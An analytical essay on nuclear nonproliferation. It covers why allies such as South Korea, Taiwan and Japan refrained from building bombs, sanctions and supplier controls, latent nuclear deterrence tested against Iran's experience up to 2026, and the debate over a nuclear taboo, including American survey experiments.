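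The problem continued. Jimmy Carter had promised to withdraw American ground troops, and in 1977 a nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that giving South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan could solve it. The ambassador thought this was nonsense, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But Lanoszka argues that allies judge a promise of protection largely by the troops stationed in their country. South Korea went on violating its inspection agreements into the early 1980s. Lanoszka also notes that its programme was an easy target for coercion, so it is a weak guide to how coercion would work against a more advanced one.

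Taiwan began looking for a bomb after China's 1964 test. It acquired a research reactor from Canada and tried to obtain reprocessing technology. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 to stop, but it later resumed work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the reactor and end the programme. The American defence treaty with Taiwan had lapsed by then, but Taiwan still relied on the United States for arms.

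### Japan

Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory. By the IAEA's measure, one tonne would be enough for 125 weapons. China's nuclear test also gave Japan a motive to build them. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Lyndon Johnson in January 1965 that he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did, and Johnson assured him of American protection. In 1967 Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. A secret study for his government concluded that Japan could make a small number of weapons but that the diplomatic and political damage would be too great. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976.

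The American promise, Japan's dependence on trade and public revulsion after Hiroshima and Nagasaki all gave Japan reason not to build nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. There is less sign of coercion than in South Korea. Lanoszka finds that President Gerald Ford's administration did not press Japan for clear commitments as hard as it could have, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. Japan also put pressure on the United States. According to Volpe's *Threatening Proliferation* (2018), American intelligence concluded in 1975 that several allies had used the prospect of proliferation to extract concessions, and Japan had used it in bargaining for the return of Okinawa.

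### How the pressure worked

A guarantee of protection reduces an ally's need for its own bomb, but it is hard to judge how strong the guarantee should be. An ally that is promised too much may pick fights and drag its protector into a war, while one that is promised too little will fear abandonment and want a weapon. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. The United States tends to protect states in danger, which are also the most likely to want a bomb, so the count doesn't show that guarantees fail. It does show that a treaty alone often leaves doubts.

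Lanoszka asks how a threat of abandonment can calm an ally's fear of abandonment. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, an ally that doubts the United States will protect it in ten years still needs American protection while it builds a bomb. If the United States threatens to leave at once, the ally may want a bomb even more, but it has little chance of finishing one safely. Debs and Monteiro expect such threats to work best on states much weaker than their enemies, and offers of protection to work better on stronger states whose interests are close to America's. Their argument also helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan resumed their weapons efforts, since such threats don't remove the wish for a bomb.

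In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller finds that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt programmes already under way. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. After that, governments that depended on American trade or aid were more reluctant to start a programme, so most of the states that did start one were those that sanctions could not hurt much. Miller argues that sanctions appear to have a poor record because people look only at the states that went ahead, such as North Korea, which built the bomb despite them. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple did so afterwards, and the states most dependent on the United States were the most likely to abstain.

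Miller argues that civil nuclear energy programmes attract monitoring and make a state more vulnerable to sanctions, which would help explain why they rarely lead to bombs.

This is plausible, and the political scientist Julia Macdonald, in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* on Miller's later book, found the argument about sanctions convincing for the period from the mid-1970s onwards. But the states most dependent on American trade and aid often had American protection too, so the effects of sanctions and protection are hard to separate. Lanoszka also doubts that other governments learned from the campaigns against South Korea and Taiwan, because American officials conducted them quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan.

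Supplier controls limit a state's ability to build a bomb, whether or not it wants one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada cut off nuclear assistance immediately after the test. Asterisk describes how exporting countries then agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under international safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Governments wrote these rules into their own laws, which made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build, but not impossible. When France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant in 1978, Pakistan was already working on centrifuges based on designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

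The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, cooperated to bring much of this about. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the treaty as the product of their collusion, since both benefited from keeping nuclear weapons from other states. Each had influence over states that the other could not easily reach. The Soviet Union had also seen the risk of helping an ally. It assisted China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, and by the end of the 1960s China was a hostile nuclear power.

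By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered getting nuclear weapons, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members, according to Lanoszka. Tighter Soviet control is one likely reason, but Eastern Europe also had fewer countries with the industry to try to build a bomb.

### How much of the restraint was choice

Some states failed to build the bomb despite trying, rather than choosing restraint. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts seventeen projects in which the top leadership clearly committed to producing a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better, since many of the original secrets had become public.

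Hymans blames the slowdown in nuclear weapons programmes on political leaders who interfered in their scientists' work. He thinks export controls and inspections were too weak before the 1990s to explain it. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. His account is a useful correction to counts of "capable" states, but it doesn't rule out a role for outside pressure. A government that has to hide its programme and buy parts through middlemen will probably run it less efficiently.

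About thirty states at least considered building a bomb, seventeen committed to it, and ten built one. These figures are approximate because they come from lists that different authors compiled using different rules. But more states seem to have dropped out before making a firm commitment than after it, and most that committed succeeded. Lanoszka similarly concludes from the alliance cases that it is easier to deter interest in nuclear weapons than to eliminate it once it is active.

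Hymans would attribute most of the early dropouts to a lack of desire, and gives several reasons to doubt that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were responsible. Many capable states had abstained before these became a serious factor in the mid-1970s. India and Pakistan, which later declared themselves nuclear powers, were not international outcasts. The treaty's supporters kept warning that it was about to collapse, and inspectors visited only the plants that states had declared, so a government that distrusted its neighbours had little reason to feel reassured. The timing argument relies on older, indicator-based counts of capable states, but it also holds with later counts of actual plants, because only six of the eighteen states that had run such a plant by the end of the 1960s had built a bomb by then.

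That argument is strong against the treaty but weaker against alliances, which are older. American protection of Western Europe and Japan dates from around 1950. The arrangement is hard to classify as free choice or coercion, because allies gave up an option they might have wanted in exchange for security.

Among these eight countries, American coercion was probably decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, and its importance in West Germany is disputed. Japan made a bargain, and Sweden had something like one. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa acted without an American guarantee, for largely domestic reasons. Because the eight are well-documented cases and not a random sample, they can't show what percentage of capable states stopped for each reason. They suggest that lack of interest was common where the threat was small, and that most of the capable states in real danger had help in holding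 back.

### Guarantees under strain

A state that forgoes nuclear weapons in return for protection may reconsider if it expects the protection to end. Levite and Dalton observed in July 2026 that American allies who fear the United States will withdraw from its commitments are again interested in nuclear options. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". Many South Korean politicians and some former officials want nuclear latency, by which they explicitly mean the ability to build weapons. Japan is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the country's nuclear energy law.

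These countries are debating different steps. Finland and Poland have no enrichment or reprocessing plants, so for the foreseeable future they could have nuclear weapons on their soil only by hosting an ally's. Finland also remains bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whatever its domestic law says. Japan already has the means to make a bomb, but dropping only its principle against allowing nuclear weapons into the country would let in American ones. South Korea has a large reactor industry, but its agreements with the United States have long kept it from reprocessing, so its politicians are asking to take the first step of acquiring the means. The United States has become more willing to allow this, and said in a joint statement in November 2025 that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

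The older theories disagree about whether these countries will seek a bomb. On Hymans's view, most of their leaders will still not want one, and past shocks such as North Korea's tests did not set off the wave of proliferation that many expected. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* concludes from several case histories that domestic politics and norms depend on security, and warns Washington against relying on norms or democracy alone to restrain allies who face growing nuclear threats. South Korea's history in the 1970s supports this warning, since its interest in a bomb rose when American troops left or seemed about to leave.

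Washington's most forceful threat, to abandon its ally, would also be less effective than it was then. An ally that already expects abandonment has less to lose by provoking it, although it would still need protection while it built a weapon. Economic pressure doesn't depend on the alliance in the same way, and Lanoszka considers it the best tool for reversing an ally's programme. South Korea is still vulnerable to such pressure because it relies on exports and imports its reactor fuel.

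## Whether states gain from being able to build the bomb

A state that stops short of the bomb may still gain something from being able to build it. In March 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The threat had some basis, because the country had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. The story comes from Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a chapter of *Influence Without Arms* on how such threats might work and when they should fail.

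A single case can rarely prove that deterrence worked. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, for example, but perhaps nobody was going to. Failures are easier to see. Iran spent more than twenty years developing the option to build a bomb, and Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026.

### Three ways to threaten with an unbuilt bomb

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to gain or lose. The adversary has to believe that the deterring state can hurt it and might do so, and that it can avoid the harm by holding back. The second belief usually comes easily when the state has nuclear weapons, since few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear attack. It is harder to hold when the state has none, because the adversary may suspect that the state will build the bomb whatever anyone else does.

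Kukoč was attempting "deterrence by proliferation", one of three mechanisms Fuhrmann distinguishes, in which a state threatens to build the bomb but not necessarily to use it. Building it can punish other governments because a nuclear-armed enemy is much riskier to invade or overthrow, its weapons might go off by accident, and a leader who provoked it into arming will face criticism at home.

In "deterrence by delayed attack", the threat is that the state would build a bomb after the fighting started and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could have at least a crude device within a year. That would be too late for a short clash, but wars can last longer than a year, and governments tend to consider nuclear weapons only after a war has gone badly for some time. China and North Korea may therefore have reason to be careful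 with Japan. The example illustrates the logic but doesn't show that either country ever changed its plans.

"Deterrence by doubt" depends on the adversary not knowing whether the state already has a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein started a crash programme to finish a crude device by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, feared that Iraq might already have one and use it on his troops. This doubt didn't deter the coalition, which launched its ground attack in February 1991 and drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in four days.

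Many leaders have believed that latency brings influence. In a talk in December 2024, Fuhrmann quoted a secret Brazilian document from 1978 that credited nuclear latency with increasing the country's bargaining power. In the early 2000s, before North Korea had tested a bomb, its officials handed a jar of plutonium to an American scientist in a visiting group and told the group that they had now seen "our deterrent". Such beliefs help explain why states acquire the technology, but they are weaker evidence that it brings influence, since officials who have paid for an expensive programme have reason to think well of it.

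### When the threat should work

Fuhrmann sets out the theory in words, but most of it fits into one inequality. An adversary should hold back if

*C* × *d*ᵗ × (*p* − *q*) > *B*

where *B* is what the adversary would gain by attacking and *C* is the harm that the other state's bomb would do to it. The harm arrives *t* years later, and *d* is the fraction of a harm that still counts when it is a year away. The chance that the state builds the bomb if attacked is *p*, and the chance that it builds one if left alone is *q*.

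Delay weakens the threat considerably. If a government gives a harm one year away 80% of its full weight, it gives a harm five years away only about a third. A long delay also lowers *p*, because the adversary has more time to stop the bomb from being built, using sanctions, bribes or air strikes.

For this reason Fuhrmann thinks that the strategy requires the ability to make fissile material, and that adversaries must know about it. States have taken about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Of the eighteen countries that pursued centrifuges, only seven succeeded. A state with a working plant has already done the slowest part, and its spending on the plant shows that it takes the option seriously. An active programme seems to matter more than technical ability. Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as fast as Argentina in the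 early 1980s, but of the two, only Argentina was then working on fissile material and only it worried other governments.

A threat to build the bomb is also credible only when the stakes are high. Building one costs a great deal of money and may bring sanctions or the loss of an ally, so nobody will believe that a state would do it over a trivial dispute. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, a Japanese threat to go nuclear would not have been credible. A state has more reason to build a bomb if it is invaded, but even then it may not. In May 1982, the staff of the US National Security Council thought that a humiliating defeat in the Falklands would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear capability. Argentina lost the war but renounced nuclear explosives within a decade.

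The remaining condition is a visibly restrained programme. The state has to convince others that it won't build the bomb unless someone attacks it, for example by accepting inspections and avoiding research that is useful only for weapons. This keeps *q* low. If adversaries think the state will build the bomb anyway, *p* and *q* are nearly equal, and they gain nothing by holding back. However, restraint also weakens deterrence by doubt, because an adversary that trusts the inspectors knows there is no bomb yet.

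The left side of the inequality can also be negative. If an adversary believes that bombing the plants would make a nuclear weapon less likely than waiting would, *p* is smaller than *q*, and the nuclear programme is a reason to attack the state.

### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann tested the theory on pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010, using their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policy preferences were. He examined how this similarity changed after one rival acquired an enrichment or reprocessing capability, and whether the change depended on how restrained that rival's nuclear programme was.

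A simple comparison of before and after would be misleading, because rivals also become friendlier or more hostile for unrelated reasons. Fuhrmann therefore used matching and weighting, which find comparison pairs that resemble the pairs of interest or give more weight to those that do. He combined them with a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change in pairs where a rival became latent) − (change in similar pairs where none did)

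If similarity rose by ten points in the first group and four in the second, the estimated effect would be six points. That estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had no state acquired the technology.

The rivals' alignment improved by 8 to 12% for at least the first six years when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, but worsened by 10 to 32% when it was racing for a bomb. Latent states with restrained programmes also had fewer international crises and could deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. American allies among them eventually hosted more American troops. States with unrestrained programmes deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) also tested the effect of latency on fatal military disputes.

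The reversal means that the plants alone can't account for the results. But it may occur because governments that choose restraint are already making peace with their rivals. Argentina and Brazil, for example, grew closer in the 1980s for reasons that had little to do with leverage from enrichment. Matching reduces this problem only to the extent that the data include what made governments choose restraint.

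Voting similarity is also an ambiguous measure of influence, because it rises whether the rival moves towards the latent state or the latent state moves towards its rival. Only the first looks like leverage. The results on crises and troop deployments are easier to interpret. All these results come from the same 33 latent states, however many pairs the dataset contains. Together, they make modest diplomatic gains plausible, but they provide less evidence about whether latency can stop an enemy that is seriously considering war.

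### The sceptics

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought latent weapons were "at best a shaky deterrent" (quoted in Brewer). He was discussing Jonathan Schell's proposal in *The Abolition* (1984) that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that the fear of rebuilding would keep the peace. Waltz expected that in a crisis each state would instead rush to rearm, because whoever finished first would briefly dominate the others.

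This is a good objection to Schell's proposal, but as Fuhrmann points out, it doesn't show that latency is worthless to a state like Japan in a world where other states have bombs. Latency could still be of some use to such a state, even if it is much less useful than an arsenal.

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark studied states that actually were latent and concluded in 2017 that "latency by itself provides few security benefits" and raises the risk of preventive pressure. In 2015, Fuhrmann and Tkach had found that latent states were less likely to be targets in military disputes. Fuhrmann's later results may partly reconcile these findings, because averaging restrained and unrestrained programmes together could hide a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

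Volpe objects that the benefit depends on how much latency a state has. To gain from threatening to build the bomb, a state must convince others that it would build one if they refused its terms and won't if they agree. Others won't believe the threat if the state has too little capability, or the assurance if it has too much. Volpe puts the best position in the middle, where a state can make fissile material but is not yet close to a weapon.

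Some invented numbers show why. A state with only a research reactor might have a 10% chance of building a bomb if provoked and 0% if not. For a state with a working enrichment plant, the chances might be 50% and 10%. For one that has also done most of the weapons research, they might be 90% and 80%. An adversary that avoids provoking the state lowers the chance of a bomb by 10 percentage points in the first and last cases but by 40 in the middle one.

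Volpe's theory is mainly about forcing concessions, which is usually harder than preventing an attack. Fuhrmann also thinks advanced states can reassure others better than Volpe allows, for example by belonging to treaties and not working on explosives. But both scholars agree that a state can undermine its own leverage by getting too close to a bomb.

### The attacks on Iraq and Syria

A database that Fuhrmann compiled with Sarah Kreps lists eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. In one of them, in June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Iraq would otherwise have made three, four or five bombs like the one that destroyed Hiroshima. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria.

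Both were easy targets compared with a mature nuclear programme. Each country depended on one reactor, and Israel struck before either had started operating, so there was little danger of spreading radioactive material. Israeli officials were confident that they had found Syria's only important site. Neither country could make much of a threat to retaliate with a bomb, since it would have needed years to build one.

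Syria never built a bomb after it was attacked, but Iraq spent the rest of the 1980s expanding its programme and was trying to finish a weapon in 1990. An attack destroys buildings more easily than knowledge, and it may strengthen a government's wish for the bomb. Some strategists have nonetheless applied similar reasoning to AI, proposing that states deter or sabotage rival projects before they succeed.

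Fuhrmann thought that working enrichment or reprocessing plants would make a state safer from such attacks. By that stage, the state usually has many sites, some underground or secret, and bombing them may cause contamination. Iran had all these advantages in 2025.

### Iran from 2023 to 2026

Iran halted its secret weapons programme in 2003 and then hedged by concentrating on uranium enrichment. By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Brewer describes the option to build a bomb as one of three parts of Iran's deterrent, along with its missiles and drones and its alliances with armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

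For about six months Iran seemed to be doing well. By early February 2024 its allies had attacked American forces more than 170 times, and the United States had at first responded mildly. American officials also persuaded European governments not to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because they feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

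Latency probably contributed to this American caution. But President Joe Biden's administration had other reasons to keep the war from spreading, which made it easy to deter. It lost patience with the attacks after one killed three American service members in January 2024, and then struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria on 1 April 2024. Iran replied by launching more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While they waited for Israel's response, Iranian officials began to say openly what they had previously only implied. In a clear attempt at deterrence by proliferation, the commander responsible for protecting the nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them would make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then destroyed air-defence equipment near a nuclear site but did not attack the site, and Brewer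 thinks Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

If so, they soon had reason to doubt it. In September Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and most of its commanders, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. Later that month Israeli aircraft destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. The nuclear option was now the most important part of Iran's deterrent, but it had lost much of its protection.

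Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats that autumn, although the danger was greater than in April. Brewer infers that they had come to think the threats made an attack more likely. They tried diplomacy instead. Iranian scientists had also been secretly doing research useful for a weapon, including computer modelling and work on metals and explosives. American and Israeli intelligence noticed, and in July 2024 the American agencies dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

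Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026) estimates that just before the attack Iran needed less than two weeks to enrich its uranium to weapons grade and probably a few months to build a bomb. Israel struck nuclear sites and killed scientists and senior commanders. Several days later, the United States bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. The attacks set the programme back significantly but left about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, much of it in deep tunnels. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

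In late February 2026 the two countries attacked again, this time aiming to overthrow the government and destroy Iran's conventional forces. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran struck American bases and energy plants around the Persian Gulf and used its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire in April did not last. Azizi's *Iran’s Emerging “Offensive Doctrine” is Becoming Clearer* reports that Iran attacked an American base in Jordan in July and that an army spokesman later called the attack a "preemptive operation".

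ELIAMEP (2026), a Greek research institute, argues that Iran's nuclear ambiguity was meant for adversaries that follow rules, but gave others a reason for war. Nuclear latency was one of several causes of the 2026 war. Brewer also mentions Iran's military weakness, the mass protests early that year and fears that Iran was rebuilding its forces.

### Whether Iran refutes the theory

Everyone knew that Iran could make fissile material, and by June 2025 the survival of its government was arguably at stake. Brewer judges that Iran also met the condition of restraint, since American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, though Iran's secret research made the lack of an order less and less reassuring. On Fuhrmann's theory, Iran should have had a good chance of deterring an attack, but Brewer concludes that its latency brought far more risk than benefit.

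A defender of the theory could reply that restraint protects a state only if its adversaries believe in it, and Iran gave them reason for doubt. It had large amounts of near-weapons-grade uranium and was secretly studying how to build a device. When President Donald Trump's intelligence director testified that Iran was not building a weapon, Trump answered, "I think they were very close to having them." If the attackers thought Iran would build a bomb anyway, the theory would predict an attack.

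This seems largely right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers decide that a state lacked restraint only after someone has bombed it, no failure can count against the theory. They would need to say in advance which steps end restraint, such as enriching uranium well beyond civilian needs. If this view is right, hedgers also face a problem, because the work that makes their threats more credible also makes them look unrestrained.

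Fuhrmann expected the benefits to be small and irregular, so one failure is little evidence against his statistical claim. But governments hedge mainly as insurance against a serious attack, and the policy has little value if it helps only in minor disputes.

A better defence of the theory is that Iran was militarily weak. Israel could expect to learn of any attempt to build a bomb in time, to destroy the important plants before Iran finished one, and to suffer limited retaliation. It may also have thought Iran was bluffing, because Iran had repeatedly failed to respond forcefully to earlier attacks. A country with stronger conventional forces or a powerful ally might have been safer at the same level of latency. This fits Debs and Monteiro's theory about the dangerous years before a bomb is ready.

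Israel left Iran's main nuclear sites alone in October 2024, and Brewer thinks American opposition explains this better than deterrence does. The Biden administration had asked Israel not to strike them, and Israel attacked the following year, once Trump had agreed. Iran's latency may have had an indirect effect, since one American worry was that Iran would respond to an attack by building a bomb.

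We can't know whether Iran would have been safer without enrichment. Its enemies had other quarrels with it, but the nuclear programme was their main reason for attacking in June 2025. Latency may still bring modest diplomatic benefits, but Iran's experience shows that being a few months from a bomb doesn't reliably give a state the protection of having one.

### The debate in Tehran

If latency does not protect a state, the state has less reason to stop short of building a bomb. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran should have developed a bomb in the 1990s, when he was defence minister. In September, 71 members of Iran's parliament had called for nuclear weapons. Zimmt, who has surveyed the Iranian debate, reports that supporters of a bomb often compare North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, with Iraq and Libya, which had none and whose rulers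 were overthrown. They also cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and was later invaded by Russia.

Opponents answer that nuclear weapons have not protected the states that own them. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten attacks on nuclear powers or their forces, including Palestinian attacks on Israel and Ukrainian attacks on Russia. His list is not very persuasive, because Iran's leaders most fear being overthrown, and none of those attacks came close to overthrowing a nuclear-armed government.

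Their more practical objections are harder to answer. Foreign intelligence services have penetrated the Iranian programme so deeply that they might detect an attempt to build a bomb, and Israel or the United States would probably attack before it succeeded. A single bomb might not be enough either. One professor at the University of Tehran thinks a credible deterrent would require at least thirty bombs and ten test explosions. Zimmt warns that some official statements against the bomb may be meant to hide an intention to build one, but thinks at least part of the disagreement is genuine.

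Since the 2026 war, many in Tehran now see control of the Strait of Hormuz, rather than the nuclear option, as the country's main strategic asset. Iran can disrupt oil shipments immediately with weapons it already has, whereas building a bomb takes months, during which an enemy can attack.

Iran could also deter its enemies by keeping them uncertain about its nuclear programme. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad 2026) describes a shift from "calculated latency" to "calculated ambiguity". In Fuhrmann's terms, this would be a move from deterrence by proliferation towards deterrence by doubt. The lack of inspections makes this easier. Arab News' *Iran turning nuclear ambiguity into a wartime weapon* reports that the IAEA could not determine whether a new underground enrichment site at Isfahan was a working plant or an empty hall. But uncertainty can also make an enemy attack sooner.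 The Iranian newspaper *Shargh* has warned against ambiguity, pointing out that suspicion about Iraq's weapons helped to bring about the American invasion of 2003.

The debate was still unresolved in November 2026. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the Iranian government, argues that Iran is racing towards a bomb and long-range missiles. The evidence for the missiles is stronger. Iran had limited their range to 2,000 kilometres, but in March it fired two towards the island of Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, which it denied. In late October the new supreme leader's office announced a policy of responding to threats with "no geographical limit". Neither the launch nor the policy shows that he has ordered a nuclear weapon. Azizi had written in the summer that calls to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not necessarily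 mean Iran had decided to build one.

On 14 November Euronews' *Iranisches Parlament debattiert neue Atomdoktrin* (2026) reported that Iran's parliament was debating a new nuclear doctrine and a possible withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A withdrawal law would also need the approval of the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation. The treaty requires three months' notice, so Iran could not have left before February 2027 even if it had given notice that day.

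## Norms against use: history and survey experiments

No state has attacked with nuclear weapons since August 1945, even when it was losing to an enemy that had none, as the United States was in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was in Afghanistan. One explanation is a norm, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong.

### Owning and using

The norm against owning nuclear weapons is separate from the norm against using them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the norm against ownership law for most states, and regional treaties reinforce it by creating nuclear-weapon-free zones. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in 1967, now covers all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. Asterisk describes how such zones let governments show their neighbours that they were not seeking a bomb, which gave the neighbours less reason to seek one.

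The norm against use applies even to the nuclear powers, but it has less legal support. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state defending its own survival. A treaty negotiated in 2017 bans possession and use, but no nuclear power has joined it.

The public also judges building nuclear weapons differently from using them. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) reports a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Half of South Koreans strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons could be morally justified, yet 69% would approve of their government building them. These views are compatible, since someone may want a bomb to deter an attack and still think it would be wrong to use it. Two other results are harder to reconcile.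 A strong majority in every country supported the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but in eight countries a majority also wanted their own government to build nuclear weapons, or more of them. Some of these people may want a ban mainly for other countries.

### The case for a taboo

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that use is wrong. Non-use alone does not prove that this belief exists, because governments could have held back for other reasons. Tannenwald calls it a taboo because people see a bright line with terrible and unknown consequences beyond it, and increasingly take for granted that nobody will cross it.

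In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. The American government opposed attempts to ban the use of nuclear weapons because it relied on them for its security. Tannenwald therefore doubts that the taboo against using them reflects only what powerful states wanted, and attributes much of it to the anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged.

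Some of the best evidence that the norm constrained officials comes from those who disliked it. In February 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, a distinction he wanted to break down. He would have had little reason to complain if the norm had not constrained him.

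Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* examines American decisions about using nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945 and in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Vietnam is an especially useful case because the enemy had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, although its Soviet and Chinese allies did.

### The case for prudence

T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), attributes the same record of non-use to concern for reputation. Leaders expected that using the bomb would damage their country's standing, and each decision not to use it strengthened the tradition. Other scholars stress the fear of setting a precedent that enemies might follow. If these accounts are right, a leader might use the bomb once the military advantage was large enough, whereas a true taboo should hold even then.

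The historical cases rarely show whether norms would stop leaders from using nuclear weapons that offered a large military advantage, because the weapons seldom offered one. Four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that small nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered forces in Vietnam. They also warned that American bases would be vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons from its allies. Before the Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell to study nuclear options against Iraqi troops. Powell recalled in his memoirs that he had told Cheney they would never use them, and that the study then showed that seriously damaging one division would take a considerable number of weapons. Reluctance and military judgement both counted against using the bomb, so we can't tell which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

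Official policy fits Paul's account better. Only China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and India makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. The other nuclear powers keep the option of first use open, which would be odd if it were unthinkable. Tannenwald accepts that the taboo is unusual in allowing open preparations for what it forbids. Those preparations don't prove that a government would use the weapons, since deterrence depends on them. But "taboo" seems too strong a word for a restraint if leaders can discuss and plan for breaking it.

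### Asking Americans

Survey experiments can test how people respond when the bomb does offer an advantage. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, so any systematic difference in their answers should come from the change in the story.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was making an atomic bomb. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to succeed. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half preferred it. Those who opposed it seemed to be motivated much more by prudence than by taboo, since they mainly feared that other states would later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

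*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) starts from a poll in which only 46% of Americans still thought it had been right to bomb Japan. Sagan and Valentino objected that such polls do not make people choose between killing foreign civilians and losing their own soldiers. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans that choice in an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

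| Bombing option | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

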